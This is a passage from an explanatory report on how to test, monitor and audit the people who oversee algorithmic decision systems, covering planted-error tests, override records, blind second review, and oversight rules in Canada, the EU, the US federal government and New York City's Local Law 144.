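A single session cannot show whether the work wears people down over time. To test this, testers can plant errors over several months and compare overseers who regularly do the task without AI with those who don't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both planted errors and regular unaided work, and suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much, but warn that employers could use such data to judge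 staff performance. Overseers whose bonuses depend on review times might leave each case open longer without checking it more carefully.

### When failure tells more than success

Many tests are easier than the real job because the overseers are fresh, expect errors and have only a few cases to review. Overseers who fail under these conditions will probably fail at work too, but success is weaker evidence of how they would do on a busy day.

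Suppose half of all oversight arrangements work in practice, and that 95% of those that work and 60% of those that don't would pass an easy test. A pass raises the chance that an arrangement works from 50% to only 61%, but a failure lowers it to 11%. By the same logic, passing a test under conditions harder than those in practice would be strong evidence that oversight works.

This reasoning doesn't hold when a test is easier than practice in some ways but harder in others. Suppose a test passes 50% of the arrangements that work and 30% of those that don't. An arrangement with a 50% chance of working before the test would still have a 42% chance after failing it.

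Many of the experiments with discouraging results gave overseers conditions that were better than those in practice in some ways and worse in others. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers had more time than many overseers get but no expertise in the subjects. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment were clearly warned about bias but worked on artificial tasks. Even when oversight fails in a fair test, the result applies only to systems of similar accuracy.

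If a form of oversight fails its test, the agency should therefore check each of the five premises for ways the test was harder than the job. If it finds any, it can repeat the test with the information, time, training and incentives that real overseers would have. A second failure would be much stronger evidence against relying on that form of oversight.

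## Override records and impact assessments

A test result can go out of date once an agency starts using an algorithm, so Green wants agencies to add a plan for monitoring overseers after adoption. Practice drifts, as it did when Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits. People's responses also depend on how each institution introduces a tool, so two courts with the same software may need separate monitoring.

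Reliance can also build up slowly, so a test in the first week could miss its effects. Spatola reports that systems designed for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave people direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

Monitoring plans usually go in the impact assessment, because several governments require agencies to write an assessment before adopting a system and to update it afterwards. A useful plan sets out what the agency will record, who will analyse it, and what result would lead the agency to change the system or stop using it.

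### What to record

An *override record* is a log that shows who changed an algorithm's output, when and why. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to keep one, according to the ICO's *Human review*, a page of guidance on checking AI decisions. A log that covers only overrides has a serious gap, because every error the overseer missed is among the outputs the overseer accepted. The record should therefore cover every case an overseer decides, and hold six things:

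- the output exactly as the overseer saw it, with the system's version;
- the overseer's own view before seeing the output, if possible;
- the final decision;
- the reason for it;
- the time the overseer took;
- what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid.

The overseer's first view is the hardest of these to collect and one of the most informative. Suppose a caseworker accepts 920 of 1,000 outputs and overrides 80. If the caseworker's first answer differed from the output in 140 cases, they gave way in 60 of them, or 43%. A colleague with the same 80 overrides might have disagreed at first in 400 cases and given way in 320, or 80%, but without the first answers their records would look identical.

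The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) suggests that, when a task isn't urgent, people be asked for their own decision before they see the algorithm's output, as a way to detect automation bias. Answering first takes time and may change how people work, so an agency could ask for it in a random tenth of cases.

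The reasons recorded for overrides can also mislead. Many systems let an overseer accept an output with one click but require a written explanation for an override, which makes accepting easier. Asking for reasons in a random share of accepted cases would reduce the difference in effort. Records are also more useful if they separate reasons that someone can check, such as a wrong income figure, from general disagreement. A checkable reason can show that the overseer found a real error, while "professional judgement" could describe a good or bad override.

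The time taken on a case is most useful when it is very short. An overseer who approves a 30-page file in four seconds can't have read it, but keeping the file open for an hour doesn't show that they did. Later outcomes will be missing for some cases, as they were in the bail trial.

A log that names staff can discourage them from overriding the system if they expect managers to use it against them. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a summary on the legal blog Data Protection Report, reports that the ICO, in its 2019 guidance, wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the system.

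### Two offices with the same override rate

The easiest figure to take from the record is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that overseers change. By itself, this rate shows very little about whether oversight works. Suppose two benefits offices use the same algorithm to answer a yes/no question, and in each office it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Staff in each office override 80 outputs.

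| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 80 | 80 |
| Errors corrected | 70 | 10 |
| Right outputs spoiled | 10 | 70 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 90 |
| Errors in final decisions | 40 | 160 |

Both offices override 8% of outputs, but Office A's overrides remove a net 60 errors, while Office B's add a net 60. Reversing 80 outputs at random would, on average, correct eight errors and spoil 72 correct outputs, so Office B's staff do barely better than chance. Their overrides would reduce total harm only if a missed error did more than seven times as much harm as a spoiled output.

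Regulators often treat a very low override rate as a warning sign. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

The 95% agreement rate doesn't show whether officers review VioGén's outputs properly. If VioGén were wrong in 5% of cases, officers who corrected every error and changed no correct outputs would also agree with it 95% of the time. For an algorithm that errs once in 200 cases, the ideal override rate is 0.5%. Office B overrides 8% of outputs, 16 times that rate, but a regulator looking for rubber-stamping would not notice the excess.

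A low override rate is more informative when the algorithm's error rate is known. Each override can correct at most one error, so the share of wrong final decisions can't be lower than the algorithm's error rate minus the override rate. If VioGén were wrong in 20% of cases and officers changed 5% of its outputs, at least 15% of the final assessments would be wrong. The regulators' suspicion would then be justified, though the officers might have missed the errors because they lacked information rather than because they made too little effort.

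It would also help to know how often officers would have agreed with VioGén without seeing its recommendation. In the Dane County bail trial, judges agreed with the algorithm in 76% of cases when they saw its recommendation and in 70% when they didn't, so high agreement alone doesn't show that they deferred to it.

The ICO's 2019 position is more defensible because it has a second condition. As Data Protection Report summarises it, the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with a system and also "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated under data protection law. An office with few overrides could address that concern with reasons, review times and first answers from its records.

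Regulators also treat frequent overrides as a warning sign. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a need for frequent human intervention indicates that a system is badly designed and that an institution should not put it into use. The ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), similarly advises that a system may have a problem if reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them. This makes sense for Office A, where 70 of the 80 overrides point to real errors that developers could study. But in Office B, developers who investigated the overrides would mostly find correct outputs that staff had changed to wrong ones.

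Managers can also determine how often staff override an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in those offices doesn't show what the advisers thought of the algorithm.

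Managers could just as easily push the override rate up. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. If an office had to reach a rate of 8%, its staff could reverse outputs at random to get there.

### Splitting the rate

An average can also hide a group of cases that nobody reviews. The ICO found this among British employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose tool marks applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Most employers thought they were using the tools to support human decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice they were making solely automated ones.

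An agency should calculate the override rate separately for each kind of output. Suppose the tool marks 200 applicants green and 800 red, and the manager rejects 60 of the green applicants and accepts none of the red ones. The override rate is 30% for green applicants and zero for red ones, so the people with the most to gain from human review did not benefit from it. The overall rate of 6% hides this difference and could be mistaken for evidence of independent judgement across both groups.

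Checking for discrimination requires the same step. Green recommends tracking racial disparities in overrides. In this invented example, judges override the algorithm at the same overall rate for Black and white defendants.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 400 | 300 |
| – judge detains instead | 20 (5%) | 30 (10%) |
| Algorithm recommends detention | 100 | 200 |
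| – judge releases instead | 30 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| All overrides | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

The judges are twice as likely to override a recommendation to release if the defendant is Black, and three times as likely to override a recommendation to detain if the defendant is white. The algorithm alone would have detained 20% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants. After the overrides, the figures are 18% and 42%, so the judges widened the gap from 20 to 24 percentage points.

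The next step is to compare defendants with similar scores. Judges are more likely to override a recommendation when the score is close to the cut-off, and Black defendants whom the algorithm would release may have had scores closer to it. If the racial difference in override rates disappears among people with the same score, closeness to the cut-off explains it.

Small numbers limit this check. For release recommendations, the gap between 5% and 10% has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 9 percentage points. Dividing the 50 harsh overrides among five score bands would leave about four white and six Black defendants in each, too few to compare. A court would have to combine several years of records or accept broader bands.

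A clear disparity in override rates among people with the same score may mean that judges are discriminating, or that they are correcting an algorithm that overstates one group's risk and understates another's. To find out which, the court has to know whether the overrides were right, and the two offices' records did not show that either.

### Blind second review

A *blind second review* can supply some of the missing answers. The agency draws a random sample of past cases and gives each file to another qualified reviewer, who decides it without seeing the algorithm's output or the first overseer's decision. If the reviewer could see the output, automation bias might lead both people to accept the same error. To check for racial bias, the agency should also remove the race of the person being assessed from the file where it can.

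The EDPS describes a similar arrangement under the "four-eyes principle", where two people check an important decision. They can work in parallel, each deciding without knowing the other's answer, or in sequence, with one confirming or challenging the other's decision. Only the parallel form gives an independent answer to compare with the overseer's.

The agency can learn whether oversight improves on the algorithm by reviewing only the overrides. Outputs that the overseer accepts would have been the same without oversight, so they can't affect the comparison. In the two offices, reviewing the 80 overrides would be enough to show that Office A removes 60 errors and Office B adds 60.

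Reviewing accepted outputs shows how many errors the overseer misses. Office A missed 30 errors among its 920 accepted outputs, and Office B missed 90. In a random sample of 200 accepted outputs from each office, a reviewer would expect to find about seven errors in Office A and 20 in Office B. The confidence intervals for the error rates would be about 1% to 7% for Office A and about 6% to 15% for Office B. Samples of this size are large enough to show that Office B has a problem, but too small to measure exactly how large it is.

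Reviewing 280 cases for every 1,000 would add more than a quarter to the work of deciding them. An office could do it for one month a year, or review fewer cases each month and combine the results.

The second reviewer will also make mistakes. Suppose they are right 90% of the time, whether or not the algorithm was. A review of all 920 accepted outputs in Office A would then find 27 of the 30 errors, but it would also dispute 89 of the 890 correct outputs. Counting all 116 disagreements as missed errors would give almost four times the true number. A third person or a panel should settle each disagreement without knowing who gave which answer. Errors that both people missed would still go undetected, and these could be common if the case file leaves out an important fact.

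The sample also needs weights if some cases were more likely to be selected than others. The EDPS recommends reviewing more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, which is a sensible way to find harm. Suppose an office reviews 50 of 100 high-risk cases and finds ten errors, then reviews 90 of 900 other cases and finds two. The raw error rate is 12 in 140, or 8.6%. Scaling each result up to its whole group gives an estimate of about 20 errors per group, or 40 in 1,000 cases, which is 4%. The raw rate is more than double this estimate because the office reviewed a larger share of the high-risk cases, where errors were more common.

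This review happens after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS points out that harm may already have occurred, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their own case. Blind review measures oversight, but the people affected still need a way to appeal.

### Random cases without the algorithm

The override record and blind review together can show whether people improve on the algorithm, but not whether the algorithm improves on what people would decide without it, because every overseer in the record has seen its output. An agency can test this by hiding the output in a small random share of cases and letting overseers decide alone. The system should still calculate and store its output in those cases, so that the agency can later compare it with the overseers' decisions.

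Suppose an office with 1,000 cases a month hides the algorithm's output in 5% of them. After a year it has 600 unaided decisions. If blind review finds that 20% of them are wrong, the confidence interval is about three percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish that rate from a 10% error rate with the algorithm. If the office continued for several years, it could also see whether overseers were losing the skills they need to catch errors.

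The hidden cases also show how much the algorithm influences staff. If staff agree with its hidden output in 94% of cases and with its visible output in 95%, they are hardly deferring to it. If the figures are 70% and 95%, they are changing many of their answers to match it, and the agency needs to find out whether those changes are improvements.

If the algorithm helps, hiding its output in these cases causes extra errors that affect real people. At error rates of 20% without the output and 10% with it, hiding it in 50 cases a month would cause about five extra errors. One way to avoid this is to show the output after the overseer has recorded a firm answer but before the decision takes effect. The record then contains an unaided answer, and the person affected still benefits from the algorithm. However, an overseer who knows that the output is coming may try less hard than one who has to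 decide alone.

The system must hide outputs at random, because overseers might turn the algorithm off for easy cases if they could choose. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of decision-making without the system but doesn't specify how an institution should choose the cases.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Governments could require any of these measures when they ask an agency to assess a system. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about clients. It requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment early in a system's design, repeat it before the system goes into use, and publish the final results. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), Canada's employment and transport agencies, its Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have assessed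 systems this way.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the assessment as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions are together worth up to 169 points, and the mitigation questions up to 77. The score places the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, and the directive requires more human involvement at higher levels.

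A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points (62 or more) can deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system scores 90 of 169 for risk, or 53%, which makes it Level III (high impact). The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, which makes it Level II. Since the directive requires a human to make the final decision only for high-impact systems, good answers about safeguards could remove that requirement.

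The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This gives unknown safeguards the least credit, which is cautious, but it can understate risk because departments score an unknown risk as the smallest one available.

Several parts of the assessment process concern human oversight. Before starting the assessment, departments should gather information on how the system will "assist or replace the judgment of a human decision maker". The questions about safeguards cover audit trails, the reasons for the system's decisions, and how clients can challenge them. Departments also have to monitor outcomes and review the assessment on a schedule. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV.

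Canada therefore requires human oversight where the impact is high and asks about records of decisions. But the Secretariat's description of the questionnaire mentions no measure of how well the human performs, such as the share of errors that reviewers catch. A department could measure this as part of its monitoring, but it could also monitor only processing times and complaints.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

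The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. These deployers must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, the specific risks to those people, and what they will do if the risks materialise. The European Commission's *Article 27* page gives the full text.

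Deployers must describe "the implementation of human oversight measures", following the provider's instructions for the system. A deployer could do this by copying those instructions and naming the staff who will follow them. The article does not require deployers to log overrides or show that staff can catch the system's errors.

Such a description can be accurate without revealing that the review procedure fails to protect people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. Between 2016 and 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and demanded repayment when the two didn't match. The EDPS notes that staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

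The provisions on reuse and updates leave a similar gap. Deployers can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, though the provider may know little about the deployer's workload or staff. Deployers must update the assessment if they think any of its elements has changed. But if overseers gradually stop reading files, the written oversight measures stay the same, so a deployer may see nothing to update.

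After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a template that the EU's AI Office has to develop. The template could include fields for override records or test results, but the article doesn't require them.

### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the memorandum applies whether or not a human oversees the decision.

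Agencies have to complete an impact assessment before they deploy such a system. It must cover seven things:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit;
- the quality of its data and the model's capability;
- its potential impacts on privacy and civil rights;
- the schedule for reassessing it;
- its costs;
- the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

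Human oversight isn't on the list. The agency has to compare the expected benefit with its existing processes, which addresses the decision-aid question, but no item requires the agency to compare how the system performs with and without an overseer.

The memorandum separately requires agencies to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies must also provide periodic training and "assessment" for the people who interpret and act on the system's output, which is a more promising requirement for testing oversight. An agency could meet it by planting errors or running blind reviews, but it could also give staff a short quiz, because the memorandum sets no measure of success and requires no log of overrides.

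Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

The agencies answer questions about these safeguards in their public inventories of AI systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets nine questions on risk management for high-impact systems in full use, seven of them multiple choice. One is "Has an AI impact assessment been completed for this AI use case?" Another is whether the system has "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". Others cover operator training and an appeal process, but none covers how often staff override the system or whether they are right to do so.

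Many agencies left even these questions unanswered. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, counts 3,611 systems at 41 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. For each of the main safeguards, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no answer. Some of these agencies may still have followed the rules, because they need to answer only for high-impact systems in full use and may have none. But a reader of the inventory often can't tell whether an agency tested a system, let alone whether it tested the overseers.

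### A checklist that asks for results

The EDPS checklist goes further than any of these instruments. The EDPS asks EU institutions to record and analyse every override, sample their decision logs, document how often operators disagree with one another, and introduce simulated errors where this would not affect the public. It also asks whether they measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions. However, the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS says it isn't a formal test of compliance.

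| Instrument | Must oversight exist? | Must the organisation record it? | Must the organisation show that it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive and assessment | Yes, at higher impact levels | Partly, through audit trails | No, but it must monitor outcomes |
| Article 27 of the AI Act | The deployer must describe it | No | No |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | No duty to log overrides | No, but it must assess operators |
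| EDPS checklist (voluntary) | Yes | Yes, every override | Yes, by measuring its effect on decisions |

The checklist gives two examples of performance indicators, override frequency and error detection rate, and the second is much harder to measure. An institution can calculate its override frequency from its log in minutes, and Offices A and B would both report 8%. Office A's error detection rate would be 70% and Office B's 10%, but neither office could calculate this from a log of overrides, because it depends on how many errors staff missed. The offices would need to plant errors or run a blind review of the outputs staff had accepted.

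## Audits of human oversight

Staff at Office B spoil right outputs more often than they correct wrong ones, but their managers may never choose to find that out. An *audit* takes that choice away from the managers. In an audit, someone outside the team that runs a system examines the system and its use against stated criteria. The criteria let the auditor reach a verdict, such as that staff did not meet the requirement to read every file before refusing a claim. The auditor's independence gives outsiders a reason to believe the verdict.

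Unlike an audit, an experiment needs neither pass/fail criteria nor an independent checker. A researcher might vary what overseers see on the screen simply to learn what difference it makes. Routine monitoring may have criteria, but the office that runs the system does the checking. An auditor can still use evidence from both, for example by commissioning a test with planted errors or reading the office's override records.

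Auditors differ in how independent they are. An internal audit department answers to the same chief executive as the team it examines, and an outside firm may hope that the client will hire it again. A national audit office usually answers to a parliament. The EU's AI Act does not always require an outside assessor. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to show that a high-risk system complies: the provider's own "internal control", or an assessment by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a government has approved for the task. For the high-risk uses in Annex III other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring, the Act prescribes internal control. This counts as an audit in the sense used here only if the provider gives the job to a separate team.

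### Outputs, paperwork and conduct

An auditor who visits a benefits office could examine three things. The first is how often the algorithm's outputs are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for some groups. The second is the paperwork on oversight, such as the job description, the training certificates and the written procedure for overrides. The third is what the caseworkers overseeing the algorithm do when an output appears on their screens.

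An audit can examine the algorithm, the written oversight procedure, or what caseworkers do in practice, and good results on one are weak evidence about the others. Caseworkers may approve every output unread even when the algorithm is accurate and the procedure is well written. They may also do careful work that nobody has documented. Auditors can tell whether oversight reduces harm only by scoring what caseworkers do against correct answers, and this is the most expensive of the three to examine.

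A signature shows that someone approved an output, but not that they checked it, so auditors who rely on signatures can mistake approval for review. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on safety-critical design work, warns that a record of a person accepting an output does not establish that the output is correct.

### One requirement, three ways to check it

Langer and colleagues describe a range of audits, with checklists at one end and empirical tests at the other. In a checklist audit, the auditor turns each part of Article 14 into an item to tick. Their examples include whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while the tester records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when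 necessary and override correctly.

The two ends can produce different findings about the same office. Suppose an office is subject to the requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but its caseworkers let most of the algorithm's errors through.

An auditor using a checklist looks for proof that caseworkers were warned about automation bias. The office passes by producing a slide on the subject and a sheet signed by every caseworker. The signatures may be honest, but Green's review found that automation bias often persists after training.

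More detailed items help only in part. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for companies that use language models in hiring. The questions on automation bias cover the design choices meant to reduce it, whether the system shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction, what information the overseer receives, and whether more than one person oversees each case. Answering them all would describe a company's oversight far better than a signature sheet does, but the company could do so without knowing whether its recruiters had ever caught a mistake.

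In an interview, the auditor asks caseworkers what automation bias is, when they last disagreed with the algorithm and what they did about it. The auditor can then find out if nobody remembers a warning. But the office may pass because its staff can explain the bias well, even though they still have it. Self-reports were a poor guide in the hiring and lending experiment. An interview can also fail people who catch errors better than their answers suggest. For example, physicians corrected over half of the failing heart-sound system's errors but mostly did not report the failure.

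A planted-error test measures behaviour directly, but an office with weak oversight can still pass if the planted errors are too obvious or too frequent, or if the auditor ignores false alarms. The test also doesn't strictly measure awareness, because a caseworker may catch a glaring error without thinking about automation bias, or miss a subtle one despite worrying about it constantly. If the requirement is meant to prevent harm, catching errors matters more than awareness, but a lawyer could fairly object that the auditor didn't test what the article requires.

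If the auditor sets a pass mark, chance can also determine whether an office passes. Suppose an office must catch at least 70% of planted errors, and its true catch rate is 60%. It has a 38% chance of passing a test with ten planted errors, but only a 2% to 3% chance with 100. An office with a true catch rate of 80% has a 12% chance of failing the ten-error test and less than a 1% chance of failing the 100-error test.

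*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of legal penalties and oversight, is more pessimistic about checking Article 14. It interprets the article as requiring that overseers be *able* to override, and argues that a regulator can verify this no better than a client can. As evidence that the duty to remain aware can fail, it cites a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help. That study is also a reason to doubt the pessimism, because researchers were able to measure the failure. Regulators have more trouble finding out whether overseers use their ability to override when nobody is testing them.

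### Cost, missing answers and hindsight

Empirical tests require people trained in psychology or in how people use computers, which adds to their cost. The overseer's task also varies with the context. Langer and colleagues point out that overseeing a self-driving car calls for sustained attention, while overseeing a hiring system may call for training in ethical reasoning. Because one study is seldom enough, they suggest that requirements may have to be based on meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

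No checklist for auditing human oversight can be complete, because an auditor could always add more items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2026), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, name the timing of new tests as one of the main complications.

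Some requirements also lack a ground truth. Definitions of fairness conflict, for example, so an auditor can't just count the unfair outputs that an overseer missed. The auditor can instead hold the organisation to a standard that it chose and published beforehand. This tests whether overseers do what the organisation promised, but not whether the standard is a good one.

An auditor should have the organisation state, before anyone collects data, which results would count as failure, because almost any arrangement can look reasonable in hindsight. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation could defend whatever it did as the best possible option. For example, it could cite a 2% override rate as evidence that the algorithm is excellent, or a 20% rate as evidence that its staff exercise independent judgement. Vague standards also harm honest organisations,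 especially small businesses that can't afford a compliance department and may give up on a useful system because they don't know what the law requires.

Langer and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, so that an auditor starts with a checklist and adds an empirical test if the answers are not clear enough. This saves money, but the auditor will miss any failing offices that have excellent paperwork. Suppose oversight fails in 30 of 100 offices. On the checklist, 80 offices clearly pass, including 20 where oversight fails. The other 20 are in doubt, and oversight fails in ten of them. An auditor who tests only the doubtful offices will find at most ten of the 30 failures.

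Testing ten of the cleared offices at random would be an inexpensive improvement. On average, two or three of the ten would be failing, and there is only about a 5% chance that none would. Finding failures would show the auditor that a clean checklist is weak evidence of working oversight. If all ten passed, the auditor would have a better case for relying on the checklist elsewhere. The auditor should test offices where a mistake could do the most harm, whatever their paperwork shows.

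### The European and international standards

Auditors would disagree less about the criteria if an official standard set them. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's recognised standards bodies, are writing *harmonised standards* at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* says these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers to demonstrate compliance. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A weak standard on oversight would therefore have large effects, because providers who met it would be presumed to comply with the oversight requirements it covers.

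The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of public consultation as 7 October. Plans for the standard changed late. In its February article *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE still expected the methods for oversight to be in part 1 of the series.

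The draft's table of contents, which DIN has published, is encouraging because it covers more than stop buttons. It lists clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Other clauses deal with overloaded overseers, the time available to react, and the independence and competence of people who review biometric matches. The clause on testing takes up less than a page. Its heading shows that automation bias is something to test for, but it doesn't show whether the test is for actual overseers or volunteers in the provider's laboratory, or whether they must catch a minimum share of errors.

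The draft is also written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the British standards body BSI. A provider can test for automation bias with its own participants, but it will rarely know how many cases a caseworker has to decide in a day. The draft also has clauses on measures that deployers carry out, and an auditor of conduct would need most of the evidence to come from those measures.

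In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure to get AI standards out sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, leaving the committee to deal with comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers could spend years following a clause on testing that reviewers had already criticised. The companion standard on quality management is further ahead. Its approval vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), though the EU had not yet listed it as harmonised.

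An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. The draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. Its stated scope is to provide "guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems" for organisations of every type, throughout a system's life. Guidance consists of recommendations, not requirements that an organisation can fail. An auditor might borrow criteria from it, but its scope does not oblige anyone to measure how well overseers perform.

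### What a map of the AI Act's duties leaves out

While the standards are unfinished, researchers have proposed their own checks. Buscemi and colleagues grouped the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 headings and matched them with 66 ways of verifying compliance. They classed each way as a control or a test. A *control* is a safeguard in the organisation's processes, such as a document, log or assigned responsibility. A *test* is an empirical evaluation of how something behaves under specified conditions. A count of their tables gives the following totals.

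| Duties | Ways of verifying compliance | Classed as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 |
| The other seven headings | 39 | 4 |

All seven checks on human oversight are controls. Three concern the system's users, who should be able to give consent, set preferences and switch AI functions off. The other four require that an operator can take control at any time, that operators can supervise the system and intervene, that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements, and that tamper-evident logs record what the system does. Automation bias is not on the list, although Article 14 names it.

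Buscemi and colleagues' scheme includes a check on whether operators are able to intervene. They applied the scheme to a real system that uses AI to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network at the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania. For this check, they described a procedure in which safety and security engineers verify the system's logged outputs before anyone uses them in a final decision. They did not report how many false alarms or missed attacks the engineers notice. An auditor could make the check more demanding by watching operators try to supervise the system.

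Scania's AI, by contrast, was tested on heavy simulated traffic and synthetic attacks. The same attacks could also be used to test the engineers. A tester would pick some attacks that the AI had missed, add harmless traffic that it had wrongly flagged, and see which of its outputs the engineers corrected. Much of the work in a planted-error test is finding realistic errors with known answers, and Scania's tests have already produced them.

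Buscemi and colleagues do not present the scheme as complete, and they invite others to extend it. They also regard controls and tests as complementary. The pharmaceutical framework *VITAL* (2026) shows what an extension might look like. It also treats human review as a control, but one that needs its own validation, because automation bias, workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can all weaken it. Someone therefore has to evaluate when the review happens, how well it works and how it fails. Under that approach, a log of the engineers' reviews would be the start of the evidence on oversight.

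### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor examines outputs. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 200 of 500 men (40%) and 180 of 500 women (36%), the impact ratio for women is 0.90. The law sets no minimum, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and this tool is well above that threshold.

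Now suppose that managers interview 100 of the 200 recommended men and 45 of the 180 recommended women. The final rates are 20% and 9%, so the ratio has dropped to 0.45. The published ratio would still be 0.90. The audit would also miss an improvement, such as the one recruiters made at Jobindex. Local Law 144 doesn't require the ratio to be calculated again on the final decisions, which would show whether the people who use a tool make its results more or less equal.

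Human oversight affects whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces "discretionary decision making". The city's rules limit this to employers who rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer whose managers treat a score as one of several equal considerations needs no audit.

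Two employers could use the same biased tool. One automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, so it has to commission an audit and publish the result. The other shows managers the score beside each CV, tells them to use their judgement, and concludes that the law doesn't apply. If its managers follow the score almost every time, its applicants are hardly better off, and they never see an audit. The law in effect accepts human discretion as a replacement for scrutiny without requiring anyone to check that managers exercise it. An employer may sincerely believe that its managers do, as most of the British employers that the ICO looked into seem to have believed.

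The European Commission has tried to close a similar gap in its draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under these guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output. This would apply to an employer whose managers have no power to depart from the score. Managers who have the power but never use it are harder to deal with, because on paper they look the same as managers who use it well.

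Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its managers have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law's scope. Outsiders can't tell which, so the study cannot give a rate of compliance.

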